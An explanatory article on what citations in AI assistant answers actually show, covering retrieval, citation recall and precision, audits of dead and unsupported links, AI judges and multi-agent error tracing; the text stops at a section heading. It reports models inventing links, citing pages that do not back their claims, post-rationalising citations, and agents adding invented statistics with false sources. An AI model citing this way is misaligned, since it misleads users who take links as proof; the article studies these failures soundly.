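# What the citations in an AI assistant's answers do and do not verify

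## What does a citation in an AI assistant's answer claim to show?

An AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many assistants search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, then add citations to their answers. A citation is a link or marker that ties a claim to a source, which is a document offered as evidence for that claim. A claim is one statement in the answer that can be true or false and that a reader can check separately from the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer search with citations to developers who build on their models, and OpenAI requires those developers to make the links visible and clickable.

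Readers naturally take a link in an assistant's answer as proof, but they could take it as proof of several different things. For example, a haulier might ask whether a 20-tonne lorry can use a certain bridge, and the assistant might answer that the bridge is closed to lorries above 18 tonnes, with a link to the council's notice. The haulier could take the link to show that the council has put up such a notice, that the notice gives an 18-tonne limit, that the assistant got the limit from the notice, or that the limit is right. The way assistants produce citations makes some of these much more certain than others.

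### How the link gets there

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, its model Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing facts and answers directly when it concerns settled ones. A bridge's weight limit should fall in the first group. The model then turns the question into one or more search queries. In an example from Google, "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". A search engine returns pages, and some models can then open a page, look for a phrase in it, or search again. In this step, which researchers call retrieval, the system finds documents and gives the model passages from them.

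The system usually works with passages because software has cut each page into pieces. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses 100-word pieces, which people can check quickly and which take up little of the limited text a model can process at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes cutting text into single sentences. OpenAI's *citation formatting* recommends blocks, such as one paragraph of a contract, as a compromise between exact line numbers, which models get wrong more often, and whole documents, such as an employee handbook, in which the reader has to find the right line.

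The model processes only some of this material. The version of ChatGPT that Gao, Yen and colleagues used in 2023 had room for about five of their passages. Models now take in far more, but search results may still be filtered first. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run code that removes parts of the results before they reach the model's input. OpenAI tells developers that the list of web addresses its model consulted is often longer than the list of citations in the answer, so the citations can be a further selection from what the model consulted.

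The model then writes the answer. Each passage carries a short identifier, and the developer's instructions tell the model to put that identifier, between special characters, after the text that the passage supports. The model generates this marker as text, just as it generates the sentence before it. OpenAI sensibly suggests telling the model never to invent an identifier and to cite only sources that directly support the text, but giving this instruction doesn't verify that the model follows it. Finally, ordinary software finds the markers, looks up the identifiers and turns them into links. In Google's football example, the first sentence of the answer links to Al Jazeera and the second to the European football association.

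Because the software looks up each identifier in the list, it can catch one that matches nothing. Anthropic promised developers in May 2026 that its document citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", because software, rather than the model, copies the quoted words from the document. The quoted passage is therefore in the document, but the model may have chosen a passage that doesn't support the sentence next to it.

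### Three orders of work

In the sequence above, the model has the passages before it starts writing and cites them as it writes. Systems can also do these steps in a different order, and readers can't tell which order a system used by looking at the link.

Alternatively, a system can give the model the retrieved passages, let it write an answer without citation markers, and add the citations in a second pass. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a version in which the second pass runs its own search, so a citation may link to a page that was not in the model's input when it wrote the answer. Other methods try to trace each sentence to its source using signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. *C²-Cite* (2026) lists the fine detail of these methods as a strength and the extra computing they need as a drawback.

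In the third order, the model writes from what it learned in training, and the system looks for support afterwards. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system. A model turns the finished text into a set of questions, Google Search returns five pages for each question, and the system keeps the most relevant four-sentence snippet. If the snippet and the text give different answers to the question, the model edits the text. One example starts with the statement that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, and the system changes only the number.

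Research systems usually retrieve documents before writing an answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 126 approaches that draw on outside documents. Of these, 58% retrieve before writing, 18% search afterwards, 20% use documents the user supplies, and 4% have the model decide while writing whether to fetch more.

The evidence is mixed on whether answers are better supported when a model cites while writing or when citations are attached afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. When the model cited while writing from five passages, its citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it wrote from memory and the system attached the best-matching passage to each statement, that share fell to 26.7%. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts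 (38.3%, against 40.4%), so the decline was almost entirely in the citations. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested more elaborate methods on the same benchmark with a small open model and found the reverse. Attaching citations afterwards recovered 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for citing while writing. On a different dataset of single claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate but left far more out. Much of the reversal is probably because the 2025 method of attaching citations searched repeatedly and verified what it attached, which the 2023 baseline did not do.

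So whether a system finds sources before or after writing an answer does not determine how well a page supports that answer. The order matters more for what a reader can infer from the link about where the answer came from. Citations added after the writing cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer, as Wallat and colleagues point out. In 2024, Google's Gemini app had a button that searched for content similar to a finished answer, and Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* warned that the resulting link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

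Citing while writing at least leaves room for a real connection, but even here the claim usually comes before the citation. In GopherCite, a system that DeepMind researchers presented in 2022, the model wrote its answer and then a quotation to back it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, write this as a product of two probabilities, where $q$ is the question and $c$ the retrieved documents:

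$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

The documents appear in the first factor, so they can shape the answer, but the formula doesn't require them to. A model that ignored $c$ in the first factor and then picked a matching quotation in the second would produce output of the same form.

### One link, five questions

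For the haulier, a single link raises five questions: does the page exist, does it support the claim, did the model use it, is it what its author released, and is it true? Any one of the answers can be no while the others are yes, but the questions are easy to confuse because all five answers are yes when the citation is good.

Early chatbots without retrieval commonly made up links, titles and authors, and a page that never existed can't support an answer. But a real page can also disappear after the assistant has used it. OpenAI lets developers restrict the search tool to stored copies of pages. Suppose the assistant worked from a stored copy of a genuine and accurate notice, and the council has since redesigned its website. The haulier clicks on the link and gets an error message, even though the answer is right and came from the right place.

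Now suppose the notice is there, but it only closes the bridge to heavy goods vehicles, without giving a weight limit. The model took the closure from the notice and the 18 tonnes from somewhere else. The limit might well be 18 tonnes, but the haulier can't learn that from the notice, so the notice does not support the claim.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the model used the notice it cited. The 18-tonne limit might have been in its training data, in which case it could have answered from memory and cited the notice because it fitted. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. It may not matter to the haulier today, since the notice exists and supports the claim, and the claim is true. It will matter if the council lowers the limit and the assistant keeps giving the old one.

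Whether a page is as its author released it usually matches whether it is true, since people who tamper with a notice mostly do it to mislead. An intruder who changes a weight limit from 7.5 tonnes to 18 makes the notice both altered and false. But an altered page can also be true. Suppose the engineers raise the limit from 7.5 to 18, the council forgets to update its page, and a web contractor corrects the number without asking anyone. The page is now right, though the council did not release that text. A page can also be exactly as its author left it and still be false because the author was lying.

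A claim can be false even when its source supports it. Suppose a council clerk types 18 tonnes as the bridge's weight limit in the notice, where the engineer's report has 13. The notice exists and is genuine, the model used it, and it fully supports the claim. A driver with a 16-tonne lorry who checks the citation carefully will find nothing wrong, and will drive onto a bridge that can't safely carry the load. Only evidence from outside the notice, such as the engineer's report, would reveal the error.

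### Support, citation recall and citation precision

Researchers have focused mostly on support, which they define fairly precisely. A source supports a claim if someone who accepts what is in the source would have to accept the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test that people can apply. A statement s passes the test for a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

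A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. Rashkin and colleagues use a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never states his age. A notice with an 18-tonne limit likewise supports the claim that a 20-tonne lorry may not cross. Support can also depend on what the listener already knows. A text that lists the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes, supports a claim about the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for a listener who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. The listener also judges the statement as of a particular moment, so a notice that closes the bridge until 30 June does not support a claim made in July that it is closed.

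Two scores build on this test. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them for human judges:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world as a claim that needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". They exclude only things like remarks about the assistant itself and questions to the user. A citation that supports only part of its claim counts toward precision if the citations on that claim together support it fully and none of them does so alone. Without this rule, an assistant would score lower for combining two sources.

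Suppose the assistant gives the haulier a longer answer, with five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Citations | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed to lorries above 18 tonnes. | Council notice, which gives the limit | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The closure began on 3 March. | Council notice, which gives the date; newspaper report, which does not | Yes | 1 of 2 |
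| Buses and ambulances may still cross. | Bus company's page, on buses only; ambulance service's page, on ambulances only | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The diversion adds six miles. | Map of the diversion, without distances | No | 0 of 1 |
| Repairs will finish in June. | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The uncited claim about June lowers only recall, and the useless newspaper link lowers only precision. An assistant can therefore raise one score while lowering the other. Liu and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a system cites every page on the internet after every sentence and gets high recall but very low precision.

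The scores also depend on what counts as one claim. Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, and they note that a sentence can contain several claims. If the assistant had joined the first and last rows ("The bridge is closed to lorries above 18 tonnes and repairs will finish in June"), a judge counting sentences would find four, two of them fully supported. The council notice would no longer count, because it would support only half of its sentence. Recall and precision would both be 50%, even though the information and links hadn't changed. Scores from two studies are hard to compare unless both divide answers into claims in the same way.

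Studies also differ in who judges the citations. Liu and colleagues paid people to do it. Gao, Yen and colleagues used a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, a common method now called an AI judge. Because a system can get almost perfect citation scores by repeating the top retrieved passage and citing it, they scored fluency and correctness separately.

Neither score measures whether the claims are true or how much each one matters. If the clerk did type 18 for 13, the first row of the table is false, but the answer still scores 60% and 67%. The haulier cares about the first row and hardly at all about the date in March, but each counts for one fifth of recall.

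### The early history

In December 2021, Rashkin and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a standard they called "attributable to identified sources." They deliberately left truth out of the standard. They thought the quality of the source should be assessed with other measures, used alongside theirs.

GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick and colleagues trained the 280-billion-parameter model on human ratings to answer questions from Google Search results and to back each answer with a verbatim quotation. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations. OpenAI's WebGPT and Google's LaMDA, from about the same time, also cited web pages, though LaMDA showed only a web address and no quotation.

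The raters' instructions differed from Rashkin's test in one respect. Raters were to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, even if the quotation backed it completely. The score therefore depends slightly on whether answers are true, but only when raters already know the facts, and few would know a detail such as the weight limit of a particular bridge.

Software could force the quotations in DeepMind's GopherCite to match the retrieved documents exactly, and raters judged whether the quotations supported the claims. But the training did not try to ensure that a quotation was the reason for the claim. After testing the system on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues concluded in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Gao, Dai and colleagues took the same view later that year, and mostly avoided the term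 "fact-checking" for their own system because "attribution does not entail correctness". GopherCite also passed on whatever sources Google Search returned, "no matter where they come from", and Menick and colleagues listed the trustworthiness of sources among the problems they still had to tackle.

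## How often does the cited page exist and support the answer?

GopherCite was a research system, but by early 2023 anyone could use a search assistant that cited web pages. That February and March, Liu and colleagues asked four of these assistants (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) 1,450 questions each. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators then compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

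These averages combine results that varied widely by assistant and by question. Recall was 68.7% for perplexity.ai and 11.1% for YouChat, which often gave no citations. Citations supported 63.4% of sentences when Wikipedia contained a short answer to the question, but only 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds no page that answers the question, the assistant writes an answer anyway, leaving those sentences unsupported.

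Annotators tended to rate answers as more useful when they came from assistants with less precise citations. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest usefulness (4.62). The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on only four averages, all within 0.3 points of each other on the usefulness scale. Liu and colleagues' explanation is more convincing than the statistic. Bing Chat stuck closely to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but didn't always produce good answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

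Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight assistants with excerpts from 200 news articles. The researchers chose excerpts that brought up the original article among Google's first three results, then asked each assistant for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the center's report in the Columbia Journalism Review, the assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 linked to an error page, in some cases after Grok had identified the right article. Other links went to copies of the article on Yahoo News or AOL.

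These percentages don't generalize to everyday questions, because people seldom ask an assistant to identify a quotation and the researchers ran each query only once. They do show that an assistant with live search can still give web addresses that don't lead to a page.

### Does the link lead anywhere?

The largest count of dead links comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). The researchers tested about 23,000 links from ten systems made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including two deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. Their software checked whether each page loaded and, if it didn't, looked for a stored copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A stored copy suggests that the page once existed and has since disappeared. If there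 was no copy, the researchers classified the link as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably made it up.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead (they didn't load), and 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of dead links with no archived copy (3.0%), and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest (13.3%). OpenAI's deep research agent had a higher share of dead links than most systems (10.1%), but only 3.5% of its links were dead and had no archived copy, so about two thirds of its dead links were probably real pages that had disappeared. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models with search, none of the dead links had an archived copy. That would make sense if the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results, though each model had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

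Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models on questions written by experts in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 links. The share of links that failed to load was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 17.4% in healthcare and 4.0% in mathematics. However, for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the software took the addresses from the search tool's records, which can include pages that the model never cited. The rates for those models may therefore include links that a reader wouldn't see.

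A missing archive copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. The archive's software visits only part of the web, and it could easily miss a notice that a small council posts for six weeks and then deletes. If an assistant cited that notice, Rao and colleagues would count the link as made up. They describe their rates as "conservative lower bounds", but these gaps in the archive make the rates too high. The rates could also be too low, as that phrase implies, for two reasons. Rao and colleagues left out links where the server refused automated visitors, and a few of those pages may be gone. Some websites also return an ordinary-looking page for any address, even an invented one, and the archive may have stored that page.

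Refusals are common, especially on academic publishers' sites. To investigate them, Rao and colleagues took 600 links that their software couldn't classify and opened them in a real browser. Only 11% were dead. Another 32% loaded normally, and 57% led to a working site that blocked the visit with a paywall or a test for robots. A subscriber could read many of those blocked pages, even though an automated audit can't.

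Dead links are the easiest citation problem to fix, because software can test a link without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that requests an address, checks the archive if the page is missing, and reports the result. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. The share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

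These results are good, but the tool could not classify 19.7% of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed, mostly because of the same paywalls and robot tests. The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The experiment did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model can pass this test by replacing a dead link with any page that loads.

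### Does the page support the claim?

In an early large audit of medical answers, published in 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues used an automated method called SourceCheckup to check whether the sources that models cite support their statements. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for answers are higher partly because a single unsupported statement keeps an answer from being fully supported.

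A broader test, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), had 14 models write research reports with web search, using questions drawn from a set of 130. Software extracted each sentence with its citation and downloaded the cited page. An AI judge then checked whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The paper calls the second check "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy", but the judge compared the sentence only with the cited page, so the result measures whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

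The results for the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ordered by support, were as follows.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
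| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks on a link in one of these reports will almost always reach a page, usually one about the right subject. For most of the models, that page contains the particular fact only about half the time. A quick glance tends to mislead, because the topic matches much more often than the fact does. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models had more trouble producing a cited report at all. Llama 4 Maverick produced one for 30% of questions, and 34% of its citations passed the support test.

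When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150 for two of the models, a smaller share of citations passed the support test. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% to 17%, with more than half of the drop coming between 2 and 10 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell more gradually, from 80% to 58%. At every limit, over 92% of the links worked and over 92% of the pages were on topic.

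Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up which fact came from which page as the amount of material grows. That is plausible, but part of the decline may come from how the software pairs sentences with citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the haulier's bridge and puts the council's notice after the last one. The software tests the notice against all three, even if it was cited only for the last. If more searching leads a model to write longer passages between citations, it will fail more often under this rule even if it cites just as accurately. Still, Rao and colleagues also found no sign that systems with more links had fewer bad ones, so a long list of references is no reason to trust a report more.

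### Right answers with weak links

At the request of the New York Times, a startup called Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and whether their links supported the answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions and answers, in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the more complex overviews. It repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

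Those last two percentages need a correction. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, gives them as shares of all overviews, correct and incorrect, in a smaller set of 158 questions. In that set, 89% of overviews were correct with Gemini 2 and 94% with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers with an unsupported claim therefore rose from about 42% with Gemini 2 to about 60% with Gemini 3. In a larger set of 1,609 questions, tested only with Gemini 3, that share was 57% (842 of 1,472). The trend that the newspaper reported holds up, and its figure for Gemini 3 is roughly right.

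Most correct answers could lack full support because Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it, including extra details. Overviews contained about three claims each, and the links supported 67% of all claims. If each of three claims independently had a 67% chance of support, all three would be supported only 30% of the time. The actual share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported was 39%. Many of the answers without full support may therefore have had a good source for the fact the user wanted and a bad one for something else.

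The newspaper's examples also include wrong answers whose linked pages contradicted them or did not settle the question. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog that was vague about the year, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

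Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so it should produce more errors than ordinary searches. These are fair criticisms of the 91% figure, but they matter less for support, because an error in the answer key does not affect whether a page backs a sentence. Unusual questions could still lower support if few pages answer them. Webb responds to the complaint about errors by noting that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google made.

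Oumi also has a commercial interest. It sells tools for building AI models, and Webb's account of the study advertises them and offers free credits. Oumi used HallOumi++, a model it had built but not released, to judge whether the cited pages supported the answers, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test. Oumi checked the model's judgments by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few errors, but that is a small sample.

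Other audits of AI Overviews have produced very different figures. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of those claims, a third of Oumi's rate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), published in October, examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions using a version of Oumi's judge. The citations supported about 47% of the statements they were attached to. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would, lowers citation recall to about one third.

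So for one product in one year, the share of cited claims without support has been measured at 11%, 33% and 53%. Some of the spread must be real, because a trending news story has many pages about it and a subtle medical question may have few. But the studies also gave their judges different texts. Xu and Iqbal compared claims with the cited pages. Oumi used only the fragment of a page that Google's link highlights, and Webb concedes that the model may have drawn on other parts. If the supporting fact was two paragraphs below that fragment, Oumi's judge would have marked the claim as unsupported, even though a reader who scrolled down would have found the fact.

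### How an AI judge decides, and where it goes wrong

Paying people to read tens of thousands of web pages is too expensive, so nearly all the recent figures come from AI judges. Software splits the answer into claims and fetches the cited text. The judge receives one claim, the text and a definition of support, and returns a verdict or a score between 0 and 1. Every step can introduce errors, and so can the choice of judge.

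Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave five judges the same cited answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. The judges largely agreed on which citations were good, but much less on which were bad.

To see which judges were right, Goo and colleagues ran them on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled. A small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the good pairs but caught only 54% of the bad ones. GPT-4o caught 92% of the bad pairs but accepted only 46% of the good ones, so it rejected more than half of the genuine support. If $u$ is the true share of unsupported citations, $a$ the share of good citations that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of bad ones that it catches, the judge will report

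$$\text{measured share} = u\,b + (1-u)(1-a)$$

Suppose 10% of citations are unsupported. With the error rates above, AttrScore would mark 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.10, or about 14%, as unsupported. GPT-4o would mark 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.54, or about 58%. The judges' results differed much less on the actual answers, probably because those answers followed their sources more closely than the labelled claims did. A judge's error rates evidently vary with the kind of text, which makes it hard to correct a published figure afterwards.

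Models that judge citations can also be too lenient. Lawyers usually cite a particular page of a case, and that page has to back the exact proposition. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 configurations of models on such citations. The models caught nearly all the easy mismatches, but their success rate fell by 16 to 63 percentage points on hard ones. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the citations in court opinions where the cited page didn't back the proposition. The models tended to accept a citation because the case was on the right topic. When prompted to focus on the cited page, they caught more mismatches but also rejected more good citations.

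Missing text causes a different kind of error. A paywalled article may load with only its opening lines, so the judge misses a figure that a subscriber would find further down. Researchers also shorten pages to save computing. Onweller and colleagues gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page, less than a typical long news article, when it assessed whether the page was on topic.

In Onweller and colleagues' support test, a citation scores zero if the page contradicts the sentence or omits the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. This follows from the definition of support, but the three outcomes mean different things to a reader. If a notice gives the bridge's limit as 7.5 tonnes, the haulier should not believe an answer of 18, but if it gives no limit, he only has to look elsewhere. Xu and Iqbal found that omission was the most common failure in AI Overviews, so most of the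 unsupported claims in their audit were ones the page didn't mention, and some of those will be true.

Partial support is the hardest to score fairly. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models answer clinical questions and back each claim with word-for-word quotations from reference material. For Claude Opus 5, the newest frontier model in any of these studies, the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of claims. The share rose to 85.1% after another model searched the sections Opus 5 had read and added evidence the quotations had left out. GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models ended up above 92.5%.

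The right figure depends on how much of the source the reader checks. A doctor who looks only at the quotation can confirm 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims. One who reads the whole section might confirm 85%, if the second model's judgements are correct. The answers were much better supported than their citations made them look, but a busy doctor sees only the citations.

Since no judge is reliable enough to settle the matter, Goo and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage. They start with $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The alarm threshold is the score in position

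$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of bad citations that one is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and $\alpha$ = 0.1, $k$ is 90, so the system flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions around them. Ninety of those positions are at or below the threshold, so the system catches it at least 90% of the time, however poor the judge is. With a poor judge, though, the system will also flag a great many good citations, and somebody has to look at them. The guarantee also lapses if new citations are harder to judge than the labelled ones.

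### Where the errors enter

An unsupported sentence in a finished report may come from an error at any of several stages. Deep research systems often divide the work among agents, which can be different models or copies of one model. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems that work roughly this way: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

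For each sentence, an AI judge compared what an agent wrote with what that agent had received. If the input didn't support the sentence, the agent had made something up. If it did, the judge checked whether the agent had kept the right citations. For example, a researcher's notes might read "The bridge is closed", with a link to the council's notice, followed by "The limit is 18 tonnes", with no link. The orchestrator merges them into "The bridge is closed to lorries above 18 tonnes" and cites the notice. It hasn't made anything up, but the notice may not mention a limit. An agent can also drop a citation, or keep only one where the sentence needs two.

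Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sampled sentences from such summaries had an error. In AI-Q, where the searcher summarised all the results of a query together, 62% did. AI-Q's researcher, which combined material from several pages, made errors in 71% of its sentences. These results fit Onweller and colleagues' finding that support dropped with more searching, and suggest that errors arise when a model has to merge sources. But AI-Q also ran its researcher on a small model, which may explain some of the errors.

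Most of the errors in the finished reports nevertheless began with the orchestrator: 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The tracing method exaggerates this somewhat, because it works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

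The kind of error depended on the system. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were invented content. In the rest, the agent had support for the sentence but cited it incompletely or not at all. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages, which is no use to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small open model, 95% of the errors were invented content. Typically the orchestrator added a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Low citation recall can therefore mean either that a report's content is sound but poorly cited, or that much of it is made up.

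These verdicts also come from an AI judge, GPT-5 mini. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q in the same way, and the judge's labels matched theirs for 76% of the sentences. But the method avoids the problem of paywalls and shortened pages because it uses the text the system retrieved instead of downloading the pages again.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two small changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one version, the orchestrator received short extracts copied from web pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, it got an extra instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, and the quality of the reports did not clearly change. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than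 five points. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. With either change, the citations still did not fully support about three in ten of the sentences that needed them.

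## Did the assistant use the source it cites?

The audits described so far compared finished answers with the pages they cited, so they can't detect post-rationalisation. The sentence and the link are the same whether the model took the claim from the page or already had it from training.

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two retrieved documents, one that gives the capital as Berlin and one that praises Berlin's night-life.

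If the model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites document 1, the citation is faithful. If the model learned "Berlin" in training, looks for a document that agrees and cites document 1, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it instead cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised and wrong. A reader who opens document 2 will spot the wrong citation, but the output looks the same whether the citation of document 1 is faithful or post-rationalised.

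Causal effect is the hard condition to test, because a model can have the same fact from training and from a document, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the answer the document has to account for. Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it. Suppose someone changes the limit in the haulier's notice from 18 tonnes to 13, and the assistant still answers 18. It may have ignored the notice all along, or it may have used the original notice and fallen back on memory once the two disagreed. The requirement allows the second case, so an unchanged answer proves little. Second, adding irrelevant material should not affect the citation as long as the answer stays the same. This requirement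 can be tested without looking inside the model.

### Moving a citation with copied words

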